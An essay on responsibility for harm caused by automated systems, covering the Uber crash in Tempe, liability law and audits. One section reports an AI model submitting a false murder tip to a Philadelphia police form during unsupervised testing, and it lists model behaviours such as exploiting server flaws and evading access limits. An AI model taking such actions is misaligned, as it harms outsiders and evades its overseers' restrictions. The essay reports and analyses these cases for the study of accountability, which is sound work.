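The difference between having a share of the responsibility and having all of it matters in the first fatal crash in the US involving a self-driving vehicle. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for testing hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

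The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
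| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Start of a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm and gradual slowing |

Three design decisions made the misclassification deadly. Whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as if she had just appeared. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second without alerting the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision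 warning and emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the discarded record probably mattered more than the one-second pause. Within the software's limits on braking, the car needed about 140 feet to stop. It was about 160 feet from the point of impact when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it could have stopped if the software had then predicted that she would keep crossing. When the software finally detected the emergency, only about 75 feet remained. Even without the pause, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39.

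The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and intoxication, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

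However, the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber had done too little about this risk. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator. It also lacked both adequate risk-assessment procedures and staff with a background in safety management.

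An accident map shows how such failures combine. Investigators place each contributing factor at the level where someone could have changed it, from the government down to the street, and trace its effects on the levels below. This map uses the NTSB's findings.

| Level | Contribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | No safety standards for automated driving, and only voluntary safety reports from companies | States had little to base their decisions on |
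| State of Arizona | No safety review before it allowed tests | Uber didn't have to show how it would deal with inattentive operators |
| Uber's management | Poor risk assessment, one operator per car, recordings rarely checked | A single person monitored the car, almost unsupervised |
| Uber's engineering | Discarded movement records, restricted braking, Volvo's safety systems off | The operator became the last safeguard and got an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact |
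| Operator | Watched her phone | Nobody braked or steered in time |
| Street and pedestrian | A brick pattern on the median that looked like a path; a crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, with drugs in Herzberg's blood that can impair judgement | Herzberg was in the car's path |

The operator had the most control over this crash. Uber's managers and engineers couldn't have known that Herzberg would cross there, but they had more control than the operator did over how often such crashes would happen. The map can't show how much blame each deserves, and it includes only what investigators looked for.

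By law, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, but it does name a "probable cause". Its board voted 3–0 that this was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and listed Uber's failings, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because he thinks a driver will inevitably lose vigilance after 72 routine trips around the same test route. Fading attention doesn't fully explain streaming a show, but Green's objection to the ranking is fair, because the ranking puts the operator's lapse above the decisions that made it likely and dangerous. The NTSB's own chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

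Criminal proceedings narrowed the blame further, since only the operator faced charges. A day after the crash, a newspaper published the Tempe police chief's preliminary view that Uber was probably not at fault, along with a remark that charges against the operator were possible. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

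The operator was therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view of what mattered but wasn't looking, so she deserved some of the blame. But she bore all of the criminal blame for a death that several better-placed people could have made much less likely.

### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working without a person in control. Anthropic had given it the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form to say it might have information about one of the murders.

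According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was more than 11 weeks after the submission. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. The others are exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic's own assessment is that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and the police records support this for this tip. The outcome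 was partly luck, because the safeguard that worked was on the police website. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives might have spent time on it or contacted the victim's family.

The case differs from Tempe in several ways.

| | Tempe | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A death | A false record, no known effect on an investigation |
| Person supervising each action | One operator | Apparently none |
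| Immediate failure | Software and operator both failed to respond in time | The model submitted a form it shouldn't have |
| Last safeguard | The operator, who was distracted | The website's spam marking |
| Time until the failure was known | Immediately | Police learned of it after 11 weeks |
| Where blame went | Mostly to the operator | To the company |

Removing people from a system protects them from unfair blame without making anyone else safer. In this case there was no operator, and so no obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. That made it harder to unfairly blame a junior employee, but the lack of supervision was also part of the problem.

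Probably nobody at Anthropic predicted that the model would offer police information about a murder. It was much easier to predict that a model told to carry out tasks on random live websites would sometimes submit a form it shouldn't. The company could have used copies of the pages or blocked submissions. The clearest gap is therefore in active responsibility, since evidently nobody made sure that the test couldn't affect outsiders. There may also be a gap in moral accountability, because Anthropic's ability to describe what the model did doesn't explain why the model did it. Fortune reports that the company attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that the model works around restrictions when it can't complete a task. That explains the evasion of access limits better than it explains a false tip.

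### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers doubt that any of this calls for a new concept. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, accept that AI can cause harm for which nobody is culpable, but deny that this is new or necessarily wrong. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. They argue that if engineers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and make failures as rare as is technologically feasible, nobody is wronged by the lack of a culprit.

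Other sceptics go further and deny that there is a gap in culpability. They argue that developers and deployers who release a system with known risks accept responsibility for what follows, even if they can't predict the details. By this reasoning, the manufacturer in Matthias's elevator example would be responsible for the half-hour wait, even though it didn't choose that outcome, because it chose to sell elevators that sometimes cause such waits.

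Both views fit the Tempe crash well. Uber knew that its experimental software would fail at times, which is why it employed operators. It could also have reduced the risk at little cost. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again. The risk was therefore not as low as was feasible, and Simpson and Müller's excuse for unavoidable accidents doesn't apply. Matthias's argument fits the crash less well, because people had written the decisive rules about movement records and braking and could change them.

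Yet "Uber accepted the risk" doesn't identify any individual. The engineer who programmed the one-second pause may have assumed that two attentive people would be in the car, and the manager who removed the second operator may not have known about the pause. The sceptics can reply that the company as a whole is responsible, and that may be enough for some purposes, such as compensation. That answer is less satisfying if responsibility also requires someone who can feel guilt, apologise or go to prison.

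The argument from known risks is harder to apply to Philadelphia, because it depends on what Anthropic knew or should have known in July. The company's public reports of more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests came later, on 30 July and 9 September, so they don't prove that it had been warned. Still, the general risk seems obvious enough that the company should have planned for it, and the precautions were simple.

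Reasonable care is harder to define in subtler cases, such as when an agent behaves well in thousands of tests and then finds a loophole nobody had imagined. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to Simpson and Müller. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but it is disputed whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. Until someone does, a company can claim that it took reasonable precautions, and that claim is hard to disprove. This seems to be the best remaining case for a gap in culpability, though the gap is much narrower than the one Matthias described and should shrink as people gain experience with agents.

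Another objection is that the language of responsibility misleads. Talk of a "gap" suggests that responsibility has disappeared on its own, when people have often arranged things so that nobody has to answer for the failure. "Responsibility" also has several meanings. "Who was responsible in Tempe?" might mean who could have prevented the crash, who deserves blame, who must explain it, who should pay or who must stop it from happening again. The operator is one good answer to the first two questions but a poor answer to the last.

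Headlines can mislead in the same way. "Self-driving Uber car kills pedestrian" leaves out everyone who built and tested the car, and "human error" usually leaves out everyone except the operator. "Claude submitted a false tip" accurately describes the event, but it can suggest that the model is to blame, even though the model can't compensate anyone or answer to the police for how Anthropic set up the test.

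This objection is a good reason to ask more precise questions, but not to stop talking about blame. If a friend died because a driver was watching television, few people would be content with a list of safety improvements. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think fair blame expresses that a wrong was done, reinforces shared norms and discourages people from repeating the wrong. Replacing blame with neutral talk of "system failures" could also suit the companies whose decisions caused the harm.

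In the case of the applicant who lost her house, the bank would do better to divide responsibility into separate questions. The officer may be able to explain the refusal, the manager who set the threshold may deserve some blame, and the supplier may have to correct the model. The bank can answer these questions only if it knows who made each decision and what they knew at the time.

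## Records, assigned duties and liability law

By the time the loan applicant complains, nobody at the bank may remember who set the approval threshold or whether that person had read the model card. The bank can't create this evidence afterwards, so it has to assign duties and keep records before anything goes wrong. Liability law then determines who pays, but it covers some kinds of harm much better than others.

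### Mapping who is responsible for what

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, propose drawing a map of responsibilities. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish four senses of "responsible":

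- **Causal:** A was one of the causes of O, though not necessarily the main one.
- **Role:** A's position comes with a task, a moral duty or a legal duty.
- **Legal liability:** A court can punish A or make A pay compensation.
- **Moral:** Others can fairly ask A to explain O and, if A fell short of a duty, blame A.

In this scheme an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it can't have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Porter and colleagues' reason is that it can't choose to act differently. A map of the wrongful refusal might look like this:

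| Actor | Cause | Role | Legal liability | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending system | Recommended refusal | Score applications | None | None |
| Analyst | Left out some self-employed customers | Check that the data represent applicants | Unlikely | Should explain the omission |
| Manager | Set a cautious threshold | Read the model card first | Unlikely | Probably deserves some blame |
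| Loan officer | Accepted the recommendation | Check every refusal | Unlikely | Little, with three minutes per case |
| Bank | Set the officer's workload | Treat applicants lawfully | Possible, depending on national law | Should explain the workload |

The map is most useful before launch, when the bank can still change the roles. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Porter, Ryan and colleagues, gives four tests for a fair role. The role should be clear, suit the context, be feasible and not conflict with the person's other duties. One of its examples of an unfeasible role is having to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. The loan officer's duty to check every refusal also fails the feasibility test, so the bank should either allow more time or stop relying on the check.

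A person whose role is fair is still not to blame for every failure. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation that liability should "always" be attributable to people according to their role, because a system can cause harm even when no one has done anything wrong. They also warn of a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the failure bears all the legal liability, often because that person is the easiest to sue.

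Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictitious collision at sea, so it is unclear how well it works in a real organisation. People may also disagree about what belongs in each cell. This matters less before launch, when it is useful to find out that people disagree about who must read the model card.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign duties more simply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to the bank's lending system, but the bank could divide responsibilities the same way. The manager would own the risk, a compliance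 team would monitor it, internal auditors would check their work, and a board committee would oversee them all.

### Audits, logs, reports and appeals

An internal audit can connect facts when no single person knows them all. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides such an audit into five stages, abbreviated as SMACTR.

| Stage | What the auditors do | For the lending system |
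|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the system's purpose with the organisation's principles | Ask what a wrongful refusal could cost an applicant |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, list possible failures | Find out who chose the data and who set the threshold |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents and note what is missing | Request the datasheet, the model card and the log of design decisions |
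| Testing | Try to make the system fail, rank the risks | Submit invented applications from self-employed people |
| Reflection | Decide what to fix and whether to launch | Retrain the model, change the threshold or cancel the launch |

The auditors have access that outsiders lack, but they work for the bank they are auditing, and its managers can ignore them. The bank should therefore record the managers' answer to each finding, and their reason if they reject it.

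After launch, an event log records what the system and the people around it did. For each application, the bank needs to log the data used, the model version, the score, the threshold, the officer's decision and the time the officer spent. Without the model version, nobody can reproduce the refusal. The time spent could protect the officer by showing that three minutes per case was normal. Once its postponed duties apply, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who discovers the mistake a year later, though keeping detailed financial records for longer increases the privacy risk.

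Incident reports let people outside the team learn what went wrong. The false murder tip in Philadelphia shows why these reports need a deadline, because police learned of it only after 11 weeks. A useful report covers the event, the people affected, the causes and the changes the organisation has made. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They reply that nobody can understand an accident without discussing its causes, and that causing harm doesn't automatically make someone blameworthy.

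Finally, affected people need a way to contest a decision. The loan applicant needs a reviewer who can see her file, consider new evidence and reverse the refusal within days. The bank can also learn from appeals, but if 50 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 20 succeed, it can't conclude that 40 percent of all its refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It would have to review a random sample of the other 950 refusals to estimate how many were wrong.

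Each measure helps to close one or more of the four responsibility gaps.

| Measure | Question it helps to answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility map | Who has to prevent this? | Active responsibility |
| Internal audit | Which faults did people know about before launch? | Active responsibility, culpability |
| Event log | Who did what, and with what information? | Culpability |
| Incident report | What happened, and what has changed? | Public accountability |
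| Appeal | Why was I refused, and can someone correct it? | Moral accountability |

Records can also harm the organisation that keeps them. A log showing that the manager knew about the higher error rate would help the applicant's lawyer, so the bank has a reason to record less. Good intentions may not overcome this incentive, so it matters how courts treat missing records.

### Agents that give an account

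AI agents act too often for people to question every action. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose building agents that can explain their conduct to people or other agents and demand explanations themselves. They borrow three phases from research on public administration. Suppose a bank's payment agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, and a supervising agent notices.

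1. **Information:** the payment agent reports what it did, which instruction it followed and which data it used.
2. **Debate:** the supervising agent asks why it didn't check the account holder's name. The payment agent can point to mitigating circumstances, such as a name-checking service that was down.
3. **Judgment:** the supervising agent decides what should follow. It could order a correction, withdraw the payment agent's permission to make transfers, or send it a new procedure that stops payments whenever the service is down.

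To take part, an agent has to decide in advance which information to keep. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. An agent built on a language model may not act to avoid them. Withdrawing its permissions would protect customers even if the threat of doing so didn't change its behaviour.

Cranefield and Oren propose a research agenda and don't claim to have complete solutions. An agent's account of its own conduct may also be wrong, just as a model's visible reasoning can mislead people about how the model reached an answer. The supervising agent should therefore check the account against a log that the payment agent can't edit. A person or company still has to compensate the customer.

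### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is replacing its 1985 law on compensation for defective products with Directive 2024/2853, partly because of AI. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. Liability doesn't require fault, but an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled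 to expect or as the law requires.

Matthias thought it unjust to blame the maker of a learning machine for behaviour the maker couldn't predict. The directive avoids this problem because compensation under it doesn't depend on blame. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It also generally remains liable for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under its control.

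However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't use its own ignorance as a defence. Member states may remove this defence for certain types of product. Where the defence applies, part of the gap Matthias described remains, because victims of an undiscoverable defect may get nothing.

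Proving a defect in an AI system is difficult for someone who can't see inside it, and the directive helps in two ways. If a claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present it in an understandable form. In addition, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

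- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

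The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules make it riskier to keep no records, but some temptation remains because a company can't disclose a document that doesn't exist.

### An injury and an empty account

Two invented cases illustrate the directive's scope. In one, a woman with diabetes uses an app that calculates her insulin doses. After an update, the app recommends far too much insulin, and she faints and breaks her wrist. In the other, a man gives an AI agent his bank login and asks it to pay a builder €8,000. The agent acts on a forged email and sends the money to a criminal.

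| | Insulin app | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | Yes, as software | Yes, as software |
| Could it be defective? | Yes, the dose was dangerous | Perhaps, if people can expect it to resist forged emails |
| Does the damage count? | Yes, as personal injury | No, because he lost only money |
| What can the victim claim under the directive? | Medical costs, lost income and, if national law allows, compensation for pain | Nothing |

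The app's developer couldn't avoid liability by telling users to check every dose with a doctor, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Terms of use that exclude liability wouldn't protect the developer either. If the user had carelessly entered the wrong weight, however, a court could reduce her compensation. The case would also be less certain if a general chatbot had given her the wrong dose, because the directive covers software but excludes information, and courts will have to decide where the line between them falls.

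The man can't use the directive because it excludes pure economic loss. It covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the agent had also permanently deleted his family photos, the company might owe him compensation for those but not for the €8,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

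He may still have a claim under his contract with the agent's seller or under national law on negligence. But he couldn't rely on the directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects, and the contract may limit what the seller owes. The directive wouldn't cover the refused loan applicant either, because losing the chance to buy a house is an economic loss and discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. She would need to rely on other laws.

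One reason to exclude such losses is that a single software fault could cost millions of people money at once. Another is that a business can negotiate with its supplier over who bears the risk. But consumers usually have to accept the standard terms, and most of what agents do for them involves money or data rather than anything that could injure them.

### The dispute over an AI liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault and could have helped with some of these losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The loan applicant would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but the bank might have had to give her the evidence.

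The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to revive such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes and should treat AI companies the same way. She wants a law that also covers testing and development.

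Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, is among those who see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents.

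The new product liability directive already covers an AI product that burns down a house, which weakens the comparison with a phone charger. The case for another law rests on financial loss, discrimination and harm during testing. A model that a company is still testing may not count as a product on the market, so it is unclear whether outsiders harmed by a test could claim compensation under the directive.

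Kokalari's argument also has a gap, because authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who lost money. Her point about timing is stronger. The product liability rules are new, most duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and few courts have ruled on how existing negligence law applies to AI agents. Waiting would produce better evidence about what is missing, but people harmed in the meantime would bear the losses.

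### Benavides v. Tesla

US courts have already divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

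In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Michigan Public (2025) puts total compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owes 33 percent.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation for Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Tesla's share of compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
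| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| **Total for Tesla** | **About $243 million** |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant. Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would be about $129 million, for a total of $172 million. The plaintiffs reply that the limit is a multiple of all the compensatory damages, which would leave the full award in place.

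The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for exaggerating what the system could do. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as support for the arguments about road limits and driver attention. It also mentions suggestions at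 the trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, which may have influenced the punitive award.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a coalition of business groups argues for Tesla. The driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the groups state that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The groups fear that a company that adds one safety technology will become liable for leaving out others, and so may add none.

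The point about false alarms is reasonable, and Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off before the crash in Tempe. That point applies less to the other two features, which restrict when a driver can use Autopilot. The fear about innovation is also incomplete, because a system that steers for the driver can create a new risk by making it easier to look away. The jury could therefore reasonably expect more of a car with Autopilot than of one without it.

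The division of fault matters less to bystanders than to drivers. Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver who was 67 percent responsible would get nothing from Tesla. Under the EU directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to a bystander. If a European court found the same car defective and assessed the same losses, Tesla could owe the victims the full $129 million and would have to seek the driver's share from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

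A single jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and this one may not survive the appeal. It still gives companies reasons to change how they design and market such systems:

- If the system works safely only under certain conditions, the company should consider preventing its use elsewhere. An instruction in the manual is weaker protection.
- If safety depends on an attentive user, the system should detect inattention and respond to it.
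- If the company leaves out a safety feature, it should record the reason and the test results. A documented concern about false braking is easier to defend than an explanation someone invents after a crash.
- The marketing team should test names and advertisements as carefully as engineers test warnings. Before calling its chatbot "your personal adviser", for example, the bank could ask 200 customers whether they would check its advice before signing a loan. If many say no, the bank should choose another name.

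## What happens when companies try it

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to build its systems more carefully. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of what companies actually do about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar values. The studies describe the conditions under which people in a company would apply a method such as the EU's list of tasks, but they don't test any one such method.

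The reviewers started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. A study had to be peer-reviewed, published between 2018 and August 2025, and draw on contact with industry practitioners, such as interviews or workshops. The earliest qualifying study dates from 2019, and 49 appeared in 2024.

The participants were mostly Western. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants (about 80 percent in one passage, 38 percent in another), but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, so they are less informative about teams that build chatbots and agents.

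### What changed and what didn't

Studies since 2023 describe a more organised activity than earlier ones did.

| | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Developers outside specialist roles also call these values important |
| Roles | Individual advocates push for the work | Some companies employ ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers to do it |
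| Fairness testing | Often improvised, or a response to a public scandal | Some companies have a regular procedure |
| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets |
| Tools | Researchers introduce participants to them | Many participants already use and adapt them |

The best evidence on awareness of AI ethics comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. By 2023, they thought people around them took it more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people at different companies, so part of the apparent change may come from who the researchers recruited.

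Other problems hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 studies, spanning the whole period, report that practitioners lack the expertise for this work, including some practitioners whose job it is. More than 120 also report that companies give it too little support. Over 100 describe guidelines and tools as too abstract to apply, and a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found the same problem. Companies still consult users mostly late and through intermediaries.

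These counts show that the complaints are common in the research, but not how common the problems are in companies. A study counts once whether two of its 30 interviewees mention a lack of time or all 30 do. Researchers also tend to recruit people who already work on responsible AI, who are probably more aware than others of what is missing.

### Reports about work and evidence about products

Interviews are by far the most common method in this research. Deng and colleagues found 106 studies that used them, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, while only three used contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments.

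Interviews are a good way to learn why a team skipped a fairness test, but someone has to test the lending systems themselves to find out whether teams with a fairness procedure build fairer ones. Practitioners may also describe their company's procedures as more orderly than they are, just as the bank's manual leaves out the phone calls that loan officers make.

Evaluations of the tools themselves have a similar gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools, such as checklists, workshop guides and fairness software. Only four of the publications directly discuss whether using a tool causes the intended change in a real setting, which the study calls effectiveness and distinguishes from usability.

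In most evaluations, each person used the tool alone, often on a mock task with public data. A data scientist might easily complete a datasheet in such a session, then fail to get a manager's permission to spend time on datasheets at work. Ease of use can also conflict with a tool's purpose, because some tools are meant to interrupt people's habits and make them think, which users may find annoying.

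Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from a list of 145 that they compiled in late 2022, so the exact proportions may not hold for all tools, and newer evaluations may be better. Their proposed remedy comes from education research, where a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence on whether teaching programmes work. AI companies could borrow its methods. For instance, a company with 40 product teams could introduce a new method in 20 of them first, chosen at random, and have outsiders test all 40 products. The teams would talk to one another and the method would change along the way, but education researchers face the same difficulties in schools.

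### Experiments on codes, advice and stories

A few experiments have measured what developers decide or build. The simplest intervention is to give them a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company and decide what they would do in 11 situations. About half learned that the company's culture rested on the code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation.

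One situation resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected inspections and reduced pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have built such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. The margin of error on that comparison is about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but a large minority of those who saw the code still agreed to cheat.

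A news story may have influenced the students more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have built the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide differently if they connect their own choices with known consequences. This comparison is weaker than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because students who follow the news might be more cautious anyway.

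In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), practitioners looked for possible harms twice. Before the second search, they read either ordinary stories or "sticky" ones, written to be memorable. Those who read the sticky stories spent much more time on the second search and found more varied harms. Such stories are useful at the start of a project, though a team can list a harm and still do nothing about it.

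Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, came closest to measuring a product. They had about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, write an algorithm to predict people's maths skills from job applications. The engineers then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also changed only the gender on some applications to see whether the prediction changed. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

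- The first got training data with a realistic flaw, in that some kinds of people were missing from it.
- The second got data without this flaw.
- The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the missing people.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of that benefit came from engineers working harder when they had better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

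The summary by Cowgill and colleagues gives few effect sizes, and nobody used the algorithms to hire anyone. The result still matters to the bank because its repayment records also leave people out, in this case the applicants it refused. The bank may do more good by spending money on better data than on reminding engineers to be fair.

In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) had developers try RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility even though they weren't internally motivated to use it.

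Developers now also give ethical instructions to the AI agents that write their code. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 files of instructions for coding agents and found that 39.4 percent contained statements related to ethics. The most common subjects were accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. But the statements mainly concern developers, maintainers and other people involved in a project, whereas public ethics frameworks are meant to protect users and society. Counting instructions doesn't show whether agents follow them, so it could be useful to repeat the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues with agents in place of engineers.

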